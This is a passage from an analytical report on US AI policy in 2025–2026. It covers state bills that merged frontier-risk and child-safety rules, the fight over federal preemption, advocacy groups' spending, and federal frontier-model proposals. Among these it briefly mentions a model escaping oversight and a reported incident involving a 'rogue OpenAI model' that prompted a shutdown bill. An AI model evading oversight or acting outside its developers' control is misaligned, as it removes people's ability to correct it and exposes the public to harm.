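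Nebraska's LB 1083, sponsored by Republican Tanya Storer, followed a similar course. The original text, the Nebraska Legislature's *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act* (2026), refers to experts' warnings of "grave and catastrophic risks" and to "recent events" that had shown dangers to minors. At the hearing on 9 February, the Secure AI Project testified for the bill alongside the attorney general's office, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the state's Catholic bishops' conference. Nobody testified against it, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026).

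The committee then voted 7 to 0 to advance the bill with an amendment that replaced its entire text with another senator's chatbot bill. The new text, in the Nebraska Legislature's *Amendments to LB1083* (2026), would have barred minors from chatbots with human-like features, required age verification and let users sue for between $100 and $10,000 per incident, or more if they could prove larger losses. It imposed no duties on frontier developers.

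The link to the White House is weaker here than in Tennessee. Axios reported that officials had pressed Nebraska lawmakers for changes, but no legislator seems to have said publicly that this was why the committee swapped the text. The committee also had a rival chatbot bill before it on the same day. Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) lists Google and two business groups in support of that bill, which advanced 8 to 0. The legislature dropped LB 1083 by postponing it indefinitely on 17 April (LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026)).

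### Illinois passes the bill without the children

In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech's HB 4705 and its Senate companion, SB 3261, covered both catastrophic risk and child safety. Neither appears to have passed. In February 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, introduced SB 3312, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which dealt only with frontier models. SB 315, the bill that became law, has the same title.

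Illinois's SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the California and New York laws. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of whether a developer has complied, the first such requirement in any state, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. It also strengthens internal channels for whistleblowers and stops Illinois cities and counties from making their own AI rules.

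The law has been enacted but is not yet in force. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor will check only whether a developer has followed its own published framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

Edly-Allen sold SB 315 as a way to prevent catastrophe rather than to protect children. In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, she presented it as a way to act "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Wiener made the same argument for SB 1047, but this time no House member voted against the bill. Much of the industry lobbied against SB 315, but NYU Stern lists Anthropic and OpenAI as exceptions, which must have made the bill easier to support.

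The comparison with SB 3261 is suggestive, but it can't isolate the effect of adding child protection. SB 3261 was also stricter about catastrophic risk, banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and this may have hurt it more than its child-safety duties did. Illinois also has a Democratic governor and legislature, so a White House memo would have had less influence there than in Utah. The result does at least show that a frontier bill could win Republican votes without mentioning children.

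### What Connecticut enacted

Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, An Act Concerning Online Safety, on 27 May 2026. Lawyers have described its frontier provisions quite differently. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) says it sets requirements for frontier AI models, and Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026) refers to "frontier model governance". A reader could easily conclude from these descriptions that Connecticut has its own version of SB 53.

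Section 2 of Connecticut's online safety law protects employees of developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the legislature's official analysis of the bill as the Senate amended it, explains that these developers may not punish workers for reporting certain catastrophic risks, such as a material contribution to 50 or more deaths. The analysis lists the section under whistleblower protection. Digital Policy Alert's *AI system design and risk-management regulation in Act Concerning Online Safety* reports that the section has applied since 1 October, though that title suggests a rule on how companies design their systems.

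SB 5 is still the closest thing to a combined bill that became law in 2026, but its frontier provisions are few and would place very little burden on a developer that was not trying to silence someone.

### The charge of using children as cover

Critics on the right saw the combined bills as a trick. *The AI Safety Racket*, an article in the newsletter The Dossier, is subtitled "How Leftist Activists Use Children to Smuggle AI Regulation into Red States". It calls the child-safety language in HB 286 "mere window dressing" on a copy of SB 53, and attributes the bill to a network from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long supported work on catastrophic risk. The industry group NetChoice opposed the Tennessee bill on more legal grounds. It argued that the White House had exempted only general laws that protect children, such as bans on sexual exploitation, so special duties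 for chatbot companies did not qualify.

The sponsors replied that both halves addressed the same problem. Fiefia was also preparing a separate bill on children and chatbots, and told Deseret News (2026) that the two bills "really come from the same place, which is AI is already shaping kids ...". In a joint letter, Republican lawmakers from several states defended the Utah bill as a way of "mitigating risks at leading AI labs and safeguarding constituents, including young people", according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

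The Dossier is right about where much of the text came from. The definitions and the plan for catastrophic risk closely follow California's law, and the child protection plan follows the plan for catastrophe. But the Dossier is wrong to call the child-safety duties empty, since a developer that broke its child protection plan could have faced as large a penalty as one that broke its public safety plan. The accusation of smuggling is also hard to support, because the Illinois and Tennessee bills had both aims in their titles and Nebraska's findings mentioned catastrophe before children.

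Supporters sometimes led with child protection, the more popular half of these bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation called HB 286 a "Kids AI Safety Bill" in the headline of its statement on the White House memo. The label was selective, but that is ordinary in politics, and a legislator who read the bill would have found catastrophic risk defined on its second and third pages.

The drafting is the best evidence so far for the rechannelling hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts merged bills, help from frontier-risk groups and tools taken from frontier laws, and all three are present. Andrew Doris, a policy analyst at the Secure AI Project, promoted the bill in Utah, testified for it in Nebraska and briefed a state advisory council on it in Tennessee. The bills also share some unusual terms, such as "covered risk" as a single term for both dangers.

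However, adding child protection to frontier bills did not get frontier rules into law in any state that tried it. The child safety provisions did not protect the frontier duties from White House opposition, because legislators could separate the two. MultiState found that states were turning to chatbot rules as the safer option. They did so because of federal opposition to state frontier laws, and there is no sign that Fiefia, Yager or Storer had lost interest in catastrophic risk. Nebraska's committee chose a narrower text from a separate chatbot bill, which did not require the published safety plan or outside assessment used in frontier policy.

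## Advocacy groups and the fight over federal preemption

The White House's objections to the Utah and Tennessee bills were part of a longer campaign to stop states from regulating AI. Federal preemption could have blocked both chatbot laws and frontier laws, which gave child-safety groups and frontier-risk groups a shared reason to oppose it. Their alliance helped defeat a ban on state AI laws in 2025. A year later, it may also have helped turn frontier-risk groups against a federal bill on catastrophic risk.

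### How the moratorium fell

The House put its ten-year ban on state AI rules into a budget bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority. But the Senate's Byrd Rule limits such bills to budget matters. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) compares the House and Senate versions. The House text would have directly prohibited states from enforcing most AI regulations. The text that Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee released on 5 June would instead have withheld federal broadband subsidies from states that chose to regulate AI.

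Tying the ban to money helped it comply with the rule but gave opponents a new argument. They warned that states regulating AI could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme as well as of the $500 million in new money for AI, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors as opponents.

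The governors cared mainly about state power. In their letter, Ivey, Dunleavy and colleagues supported Trump's aim of American AI dominance but not a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens". Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the group, and her office's *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress* lists three AI laws she had signed that year, on intellectual property, the use of people's likenesses and AI-made child abuse material. The governors of Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska, the three states where combined bills failed in 2026, also signed the letter.

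Frontier-risk groups did a good deal of the organising. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and two consumer groups ran a petition that had more than 25,000 signatures by 4 June, as Axios' *Nonprofits launch petition against AI moratorium* (2025) reported. ARI and Encode also helped Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction organise the state legislators' letter, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*.

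In public, though, these groups mostly talked about harms that had already happened. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* includes a statement from Encode warning about deepfake pornography and scams against older people. The same page quotes an op-ed by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that came closer to frontier risk. He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, so he called a ten-year freeze "far too blunt an instrument".

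Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the ban's loudest Republican opponent. Her state has a large music industry and a law, the ELVIS Act, against using AI to copy artists' voices and likenesses. She had asked the Senate majority leader to remove the ban in a letter that Rand Paul and Josh Hawley reportedly also signed, and two more Republicans had expressed concerns, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so four of them could have removed the ban by voting with a united Democratic party.

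On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn made a deal with Cruz. The ban would last five years instead of ten and would spare state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. But states would have to show that these laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, Axios (2025) reported.

The next day a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) told the Senate's leaders that this condition cancelled the exemption, because a law written to deal with AI burdens AI on purpose and so would fail the test. Common Sense Media, Encode, Young People's Alliance and ARI signed first. The other signers included the Future of Life Institute, the Institute for Family Studies, the law firm behind Megan Garcia's suit, and Doug Fiefia, who introduced Utah's combined bill seven months later. The letter's arguments concern children, artists and consumers, and it never mentions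 catastrophic risk. ARI's announcement, *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Block Moratorium* (MacKenzie), offered to put reporters in touch with "parent survivors".

Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined Democrats in an amendment to remove the ban altogether. According to her office's *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), she feared that the provision would let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", and she would not block the states until Congress had passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and a privacy law. Early on Tuesday 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban. Cruz voted against his own provision, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it.

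The margin exaggerates how many senators had opposed the ban, since its supporters had little reason to defend it once it was lost. Blackburn's reversal is the best-documented turning point, and she attributed it to the harm to children and artists. In *Victory Dangerous A.I. Moratorium Struck Down*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which campaigns against pornography and trafficking, credits the advocates' pressure. NCOSE raises money on its victories and so has reason to overstate its part, but the sequence of events over those three days supports the claim. The broadband money and the governors' dislike of federal control could still have defeated the ban without her.

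The vote mattered a great deal for frontier rules because the House version would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53, which was still before its legislature, and New York from enforcing the RAISE Act, which was awaiting the governor's decision. The effect of the Senate version is less certain, because states with AI laws and healthy budgets might have given up the money, as the coalition's letter predicted. Frontier-risk groups protected the states' freedom to pass frontier laws largely by arguing about children. This is good evidence for rechannelling, although the campaign itself produced no frontier rule.

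### An exemption that shrank

Republicans considered adding preemption to a defence bill that autumn, and more than 250 organisations objected, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). Trump then acted without Congress. In his order of 11 December, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and make states with such laws ineligible for some of the remaining broadband money. He also told two advisers to draft a recommendation for a federal law preempting conflicting state laws.

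The well-known child-safety exemption in section 8(b) applies only to the advisers' proposals, which could not call for preempting lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI. Nothing in the order stopped the task force from suing over a chatbot law, or the Commerce Department from listing one. NCOSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI* pointed this out within days, and noted that officials had to consult the president's AI advisers but not child-safety groups.

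The White House published the recommendation on 20 March 2026 in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework first calls on Congress to require age checks, parental controls, and features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation on AI services that minors are likely to use. It then advises Congress to bar states from regulating "AI development" at all. It also opposes a new federal regulator for AI, but calls for national-security agencies to have enough expertise to understand frontier models.

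By then the exemption had narrowed. In December it had covered "child safety protections", but in March it covered "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child abuse material. In *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Kraus (2026) writes that the new wording may protect only laws that reach AI incidentally. On that reading, a ban on abuse images would survive because it applies however the image was made, but SB 243 might not, since it applies only to chatbots. Another passage of the framework mentions "particular laws to protect children", which could support a broader reading. Among rules for frontier models, Kraus thinks SB 53's published safety plans are a likelier target than its incident reports, because the plans concern how companies develop models.

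The framework split groups that had fought the moratorium together. In *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* (2026), ARI's president, former congressman Brad Carson, attacked the framework mainly for what it would do to children. He argued that if states cannot regulate development, they cannot require companies to test a product before releasing it. He compared this to letting families sue after a plane crash while forbidding anyone to test the plane. The comparison would apply equally to a model that could help make a biological weapon, but Carson used it for chatbots and abuse images.

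Janet Kelly, who runs a coalition of conservative family groups called the Alliance for a Better Future, told The Daily Signal that the framework was "an excellent start" and welcomed its age checks. She also wanted Congress to add KOSA and Hawley's GUARD Act. In *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the framework, saw it as meeting a condition that had emerged from the moratorium fight, which was that Congress should not preempt state laws without a national framework to replace them.

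### Did the exemption steer states towards chatbots?

States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026. The only law they enacted on frontier models was Connecticut's protection for whistleblowers, though the Illinois legislature had also passed a frontier bill that the governor had not yet signed. This is roughly what one would expect if states were following the president's signals. Babwah Brennen, more cautiously, thinks federal pressure probably influenced what states enacted, but that child safety and data centres would have attracted attention without the order. Trump may have reduced the order's chilling effect by naming them as exempt.

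The order also exempted data centres. States had enacted 28 laws on data centres by 1 July 2026, compared with 27 by the same date in 2025. Over the same period, AI laws on subjects other than companion chatbots fell from 120 to 95. Both exempt subjects held steady or grew while the rest declined, which fits Babwah Brennen's cautious version quite well. However, data centres also angered people in many places for local reasons, especially electricity prices. Consumer-protection laws on AI also spread, in states run by either party, although the order did not clearly exempt them.

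The threat to broadband money seems to have had little effect. If it had worked, states with more money at stake should have been less willing to pass AI laws. On 1 July 2026, the states that had passed one were in line for an average of $742 million, and those that had not for $921 million, but this difference depended on a single state. Babwah Brennen calculated that moving California to the first group would reverse the order, to $874 million and $780 million, and California did enact AI laws that September.

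Chatbot laws had many other causes, including the families' lawsuits and the California and New York laws that other states could copy. Carson describes Trump's exemption for chatbot laws as a concession, made after child-safety advocates, artists and state lawmakers had twice helped to defeat preemption in Congress. If he is right, Trump exempted these laws because they already had strong political support before the order.

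The order probably influenced which duties legislators removed more than which subjects they took up. Tennessee's sponsor cut the frontier half of his bill after a call from the White House, but he had introduced the child-safety half himself. Comparing bills filed before 11 December with those filed afterwards would test this better than comparing yearly totals.

### What frontier-risk groups did with child safety

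The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, launched a campaign called Protect What's Human in February 2026. It planned to spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). The advertisements praise human work, and the announcement quotes Garcia on chatbots that have "invaded our homes and children's lives". The announcement mentions extreme risk only in the standard description of the institute at the end. In March 2026, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions.

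The institute kept working on its original subject. It organised a call to prohibit superintelligence, and it had funded 30 projects by online creators about AI safety, with plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. That rate comes to $1.2 million a year, much less than the maximum budget for Protect What's Human. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, was also paying YouTubers to warn viewers directly about human extinction. Displacement predicts that frontier-risk groups will lose access or change the subject. Some changed the subject when they addressed the general public but kept working on catastrophic risk.

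The Alliance for a Better Future, which Kelly leads, had different origins. *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech* (Macias, 2026) reports that it launched on 30 March 2026 with a video of parents testifying about chatbots, and expected to spend at least eight figures that year. Its policy council includes people from NCOSE, the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the Family Policy Alliance. Macias describes the coalition as building on earlier battles over children's online safety, as would be expected if it had developed separately. She names no donors, so the group's membership is better evidence of its independence than its funding.

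The largest fund, Leading the Future, was on the other side. This network supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, and it launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* names the network's main backers as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and says it copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that had spent heavily to defeat that industry's critics. Meta started a separate fund for California.

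Child-safety and AI safety groups campaigned together against Leading the Future. In April 2026 Tech Oversight and 13 other organisations asked Democrats in Congress to reject the fund's endorsements. In their letter, published in Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), they accused the fund of supporting preemption that would abolish state protections for children and workers, but did not raise catastrophic risk.

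On the frontier-risk side, ARI has ties to Public First, a network of political funds. The policy writer Anton Leicht, who had argued against narrow child-safety rules in 2025, describes the network's main contest in *The Flood*. Public First and Leading the Future spent heavily on opposite sides of a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, was running. Bores lost to the early favourite, Micah Lasher. Leicht thinks the fight made other politicians reluctant to discuss AI at all.

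| | Sum | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading the Future, promised** | More than $100 million | Launch, August 2025 |
| **Leading the Future, received** | Over $50 million | Its opponents, April 2026 |
| **Spending in support of Bores** | $19 million | Leicht |
| **Alliance for a Better Future** | $10 million or more | Its plan for 2026 |
| **Protect What's Human** | Up to $8 million | Its launch plan |

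Most of these figures are plans or opponents' claims, and only official filings could show what each side spent. The spending also can't be divided neatly between catastrophic risk and child safety, because money spent against preemption protected both SB 53 and SB 243, which was much of the alliance's appeal.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that tested this alliance. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have given groups concerned with frontier risk federal rules on catastrophic risk in exchange for three years of preemption.

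Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bill that would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model they use internally escapes oversight. They would also have to explain how they protect models from theft and respond to safety incidents. Fines could reach $1 million a day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53, so a breach lasting 30 days could cost 30 times as much under the federal draft. The bill would also strengthen and fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models.

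In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Laws on how people use or deploy AI would remain. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

ARI rejected the draft. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the bill would turn the current minimum for state rules into a federal maximum while the technology was changing quickly. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the bill, partly because states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

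Leicht liked the draft and blames the alliance for its reception. In his account, ARI and its allies had deliberately chosen to wait, believing that any deal would improve with time, and to join a coalition broad enough to defeat the moratorium. That coalition was good at blocking proposals but agreed on little else. Most of its members, such as child-safety groups and labour unions, would never give up state laws in return for rules on frontier models alone.

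ARI's advertising supports part of this. It ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. According to Leicht, the campaign ignored what the draft would do for safety and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and one advertisement ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. The campaign began a few days before the draft came out. ARI may have known roughly what was coming, but the timing suggests that it objected to preemption itself more than to the terms of this draft.

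ARI's objections are also reasonable if one considers only the risks from frontier models. California's law had been in force since January 2026, New York's was due to take effect a year later, and the Illinois legislature had just passed a bill with outside audits. Most leading developers are in California and already had to publish safety plans, so the federal version would have added fairly little beyond larger fines and a stronger testing body. It would also have prevented states from responding to new dangers with stricter rules on development for three years. An advocate who cared only about catastrophe and expected models to improve quickly could reject it for that reason.

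However, state legislation was less promising than it seemed. The White House had just helped stop frontier AI rules in Utah and Tennessee, and only states run by Democrats had passed any. Anyone who doubted that more states would act had more reason to accept the federal offer.

Child-safety groups also had a stake in the draft, even though it did not preempt laws on deployment. A court would have had to decide whether a state rule requiring a risk assessment before a chatbot's release, like the one California passed that September, counted as regulating development. Carson had made much the same complaint about the March framework, so the two sides of the alliance shared an interest.

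Leicht offers no evidence that frontier-risk groups wanted this deal and refused it to keep their partners, so he hasn't shown that the alliance made a deal impossible. His first explanation, that they expected better terms later, would be enough to account for their refusal. He also concedes that the bill was very unlikely to pass, so the alliance probably didn't prevent a national frontier law in 2026. He is more convincing when he worries that politicians who saw what happened to Trahan may hesitate to propose a similar trade.

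### The White House offers a different trade

Six days after the draft appeared, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) described another bargain, which Axios had first reported. The White House was negotiating with senators over three years of preemption in exchange for three online safety measures, and Blackburn was leading work on the text.

| | Great American AI Act draft | White House offer |
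|---|---|---|
| **What Congress would enact** | Safety plans and other duties for frontier developers | KOSA, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas of people, and age verification |
| **State laws blocked** | Those on the development of AI models | AI laws, with the scope in dispute |
| **Length** | Three years | Three years |
| **Main beneficiaries** | People concerned about catastrophic risk | Child-safety groups and artists |

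Blackburn had practically set this condition in July 2025, when she said Congress could not block the states until it had passed KOSA. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had been open about the strategy in March, when he told The Daily Signal that protecting children was a key provision that would make a national framework "all work and come together".

This is the closest example so far of the exchange that the substitution hypothesis describes, in which companies accept child-safety rules in return for relief from broader ones. But the hypothesis is about companies, and this offer came from the White House. KOSA would also be demanding for companies, because the Senate version's "duty of care" would require platforms to take reasonable steps to reduce harm from features such as endless scrolling. The backers of Leading the Future would presumably have liked the preemption but disliked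 having to accept KOSA to get it.

The trade soon stalled because, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026), the House and Senate were far from agreement, factions in the White House disagreed about how many state laws to override, and child-safety groups were uncomfortable with preemption. The House's KIDS Act left out the duty of care, and *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026) called the bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability". Trump met Blackburn and Cruz on 20 July but did not endorse her package, according to press reports cited in IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

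The child-safety groups' discomfort complicates Leicht's argument. He thought they would refuse to give up state laws for a frontier bill that did nothing for them, but many were also reluctant when the offer included KOSA, which they had wanted for four years. They seem to have objected to preemption itself, at least in the forms proposed. Kelly welcomed the March framework, which suggests that some family groups might have accepted a better-drafted version. Blackburn's own draft bill from March, for example, would have let states keep any law that protected minors more strongly than the federal one.

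## Frontier risk back on the federal agenda in 2026

Child safety stayed high on the political agenda throughout 2026. A Senate committee approved the GUARD Act in April, the House passed the KIDS Act in June, and Newsom signed Adam's Law in September. In the same months, the Trump administration restricted access to two AI models, House members introduced three bills on frontier models within four weeks, and senior senators from both parties began drafting a power to block unsafe releases. This suggests that attention to children had not been keeping catastrophic risk off the agenda. Congress does not seem to have enacted any of the frontier-model proposals by early December, but they went well beyond anything it had seriously considered in 2025.

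### Mythos and the White House

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. That ability can be used to repair software or to break into it. Large cyberattacks are among the catastrophes that the state frontier laws cover, and with Mythos people could measure an ability that had been part of a forecast, although nobody had yet suffered the harm. According to CSIS, the model prompted the White House to consider reviewing the most capable systems before release, for the first time under this administration. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

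The order Trump issued in June was milder. It set up a voluntary framework in which companies can give the government access to models before releasing them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Biden's 2023 order had required companies to report the results of their own safety tests. Under Trump's framework a company can refuse to take part, but if it agrees, officials can examine the model itself.

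On 12 June the government went much further, using export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, to block anyone who was not a US citizen from using Mythos or Fable, another Anthropic model. The state frontier laws leave developers to decide who may use a model. But the directive did not require anyone to make the models safer, and an American could still have misused them.

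Neither measure concerned children or needed a vote in Congress. The administration had helped to stop frontier bills in Utah and Tennessee months earlier. CSIS concludes that the administration still firmly opposed regulation, but that its opposition had limits, which became visible when a model crossed a new threshold of ability. The White House may have objected less to controls on frontier models than to states imposing them.

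### Three House bills in four weeks

The first of the summer's House bills, introduced on 25 June, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities in their frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Two more followed on 23 July.

One bipartisan bill, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Lieu said the country needed the bill to prevent "catastrophic harm". Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, connects the bill to an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving a rogue OpenAI model.

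The ability to shut a model down completely had been one of the most disputed requirements in SB 1047. CSIS compared frontier rules through June 2026 and found that the idea had lost support and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included it. Within weeks, Lieu proposed a stronger version in Congress, which would let the government decide whether to shut a model down. This is the best example in 2026 of an incident reviving a specific proposal.

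The other bill of 23 July was the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would require the largest frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits, and would place lighter duties on smaller ones. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the Republican Scott Franklin and the Democrat Lori Trahan among its five original cosponsors. The bill came from the broader Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

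Leicht worried that the June advertising campaign against Trahan might make politicians reluctant to propose federal frontier rules. But she was cosponsoring a new bill seven weeks after the first draft came out, which counts against that worry.

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). One of the 11 would require developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits, a description that matches the FRONTIER Act. The House had taken up the KIDS Act in June, so child safety still had the easier path to a vote.

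| Proposal | Date | Main sponsors | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **House reporting bill** | 25 June | – | Make developers report dangerous capabilities | Introduced |
| **"Kill switch" bill** | 23 July | Lieu (D) | Let Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies | Introduced |
| **FRONTIER Act** | 23 July | Obernolte (R), Franklin (R), Trahan (D) | Require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk | Apparently approved in committee; no floor vote by mid-September |
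| **Senate draft** | Reported in September | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Create a duty of care and a power to block releases | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |

### The Senate draft

On 10 September, the day Newsom signed Adam's Law, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Reuters published the main terms a day later. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The commerce secretary might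 also gain the power to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

None of the three state frontier laws lets a government stop a model's release. The Senate draft would give the federal government that power and, in exchange, override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who would run the safety tests, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

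The three negotiators were John Thune, the Senate majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In July 2024 Cruz had called the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical". In 2026 he wrote on X that he was working with Thune and Klobuchar on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. He had already accepted in 2024 that Congress could guard against some specific dangers, so his position changed less than these statements suggest.

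Public alarm rose while the senators were negotiating. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced that he had resigned, partly because people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". AI-related shares fell worldwide on Monday 14 September after leaders of some of the largest companies called for slower development, according to Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Solender reported the next day in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

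But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), published the same day, reported that agreement was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation. Roll Call's account better matched the next few weeks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that in October the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee released her own framework for catastrophic risks, on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Her separate framework suggests that the September talks had not produced a text the whole party could support.

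### The markup that Cruz cancelled

Cruz had scheduled a markup, the session in which a committee amends bills and votes on them, before the August recess. Stan reports that he cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. In September he said the committee might hold one after all.

The most direct sign of displacement in the record of federal AI policy is the chairman's statement that he was giving up one of the committee's sessions for the sake of children.

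Cruz's explanation may be incomplete. Chairmen often cancel markups because they lack the votes or the text is not ready, and child safety is an attractive reason to give in public. Negotiators were still arguing in mid-September over who would test models, so an earlier session might have had little to vote on. The delay was also short, since Cruz was working on catastrophic risk again within weeks, but even two months can matter in a Congress that ends in January.

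The events of 2026 are therefore strong evidence that child safety had not pushed catastrophic risk off the agenda permanently. They are much weaker evidence on whether child safety had reduced attention to it slightly or temporarily. Mythos, the OpenAI incident and the September alarm were large shocks that could have forced frontier risk onto a crowded agenda even if child safety had kept it off in a quieter year such as 2025.

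### What candidates ran on in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. By mid-November they had 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. According to the law firm WilmerHale's alert *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), AI stood out as a new issue, and candidates from both parties campaigned on concerns about lost jobs, rising utility bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

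Catastrophic risk is not on that list. All three concerns are close to voters' daily lives, and two are unrelated to child safety, so harm to children was only one of several present harms competing for candidates' attention. Data centres produced the clearest results. Voters in more than 30 places across nine states approved moratoriums, bans or other limits on them, and Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to Semafor reports quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

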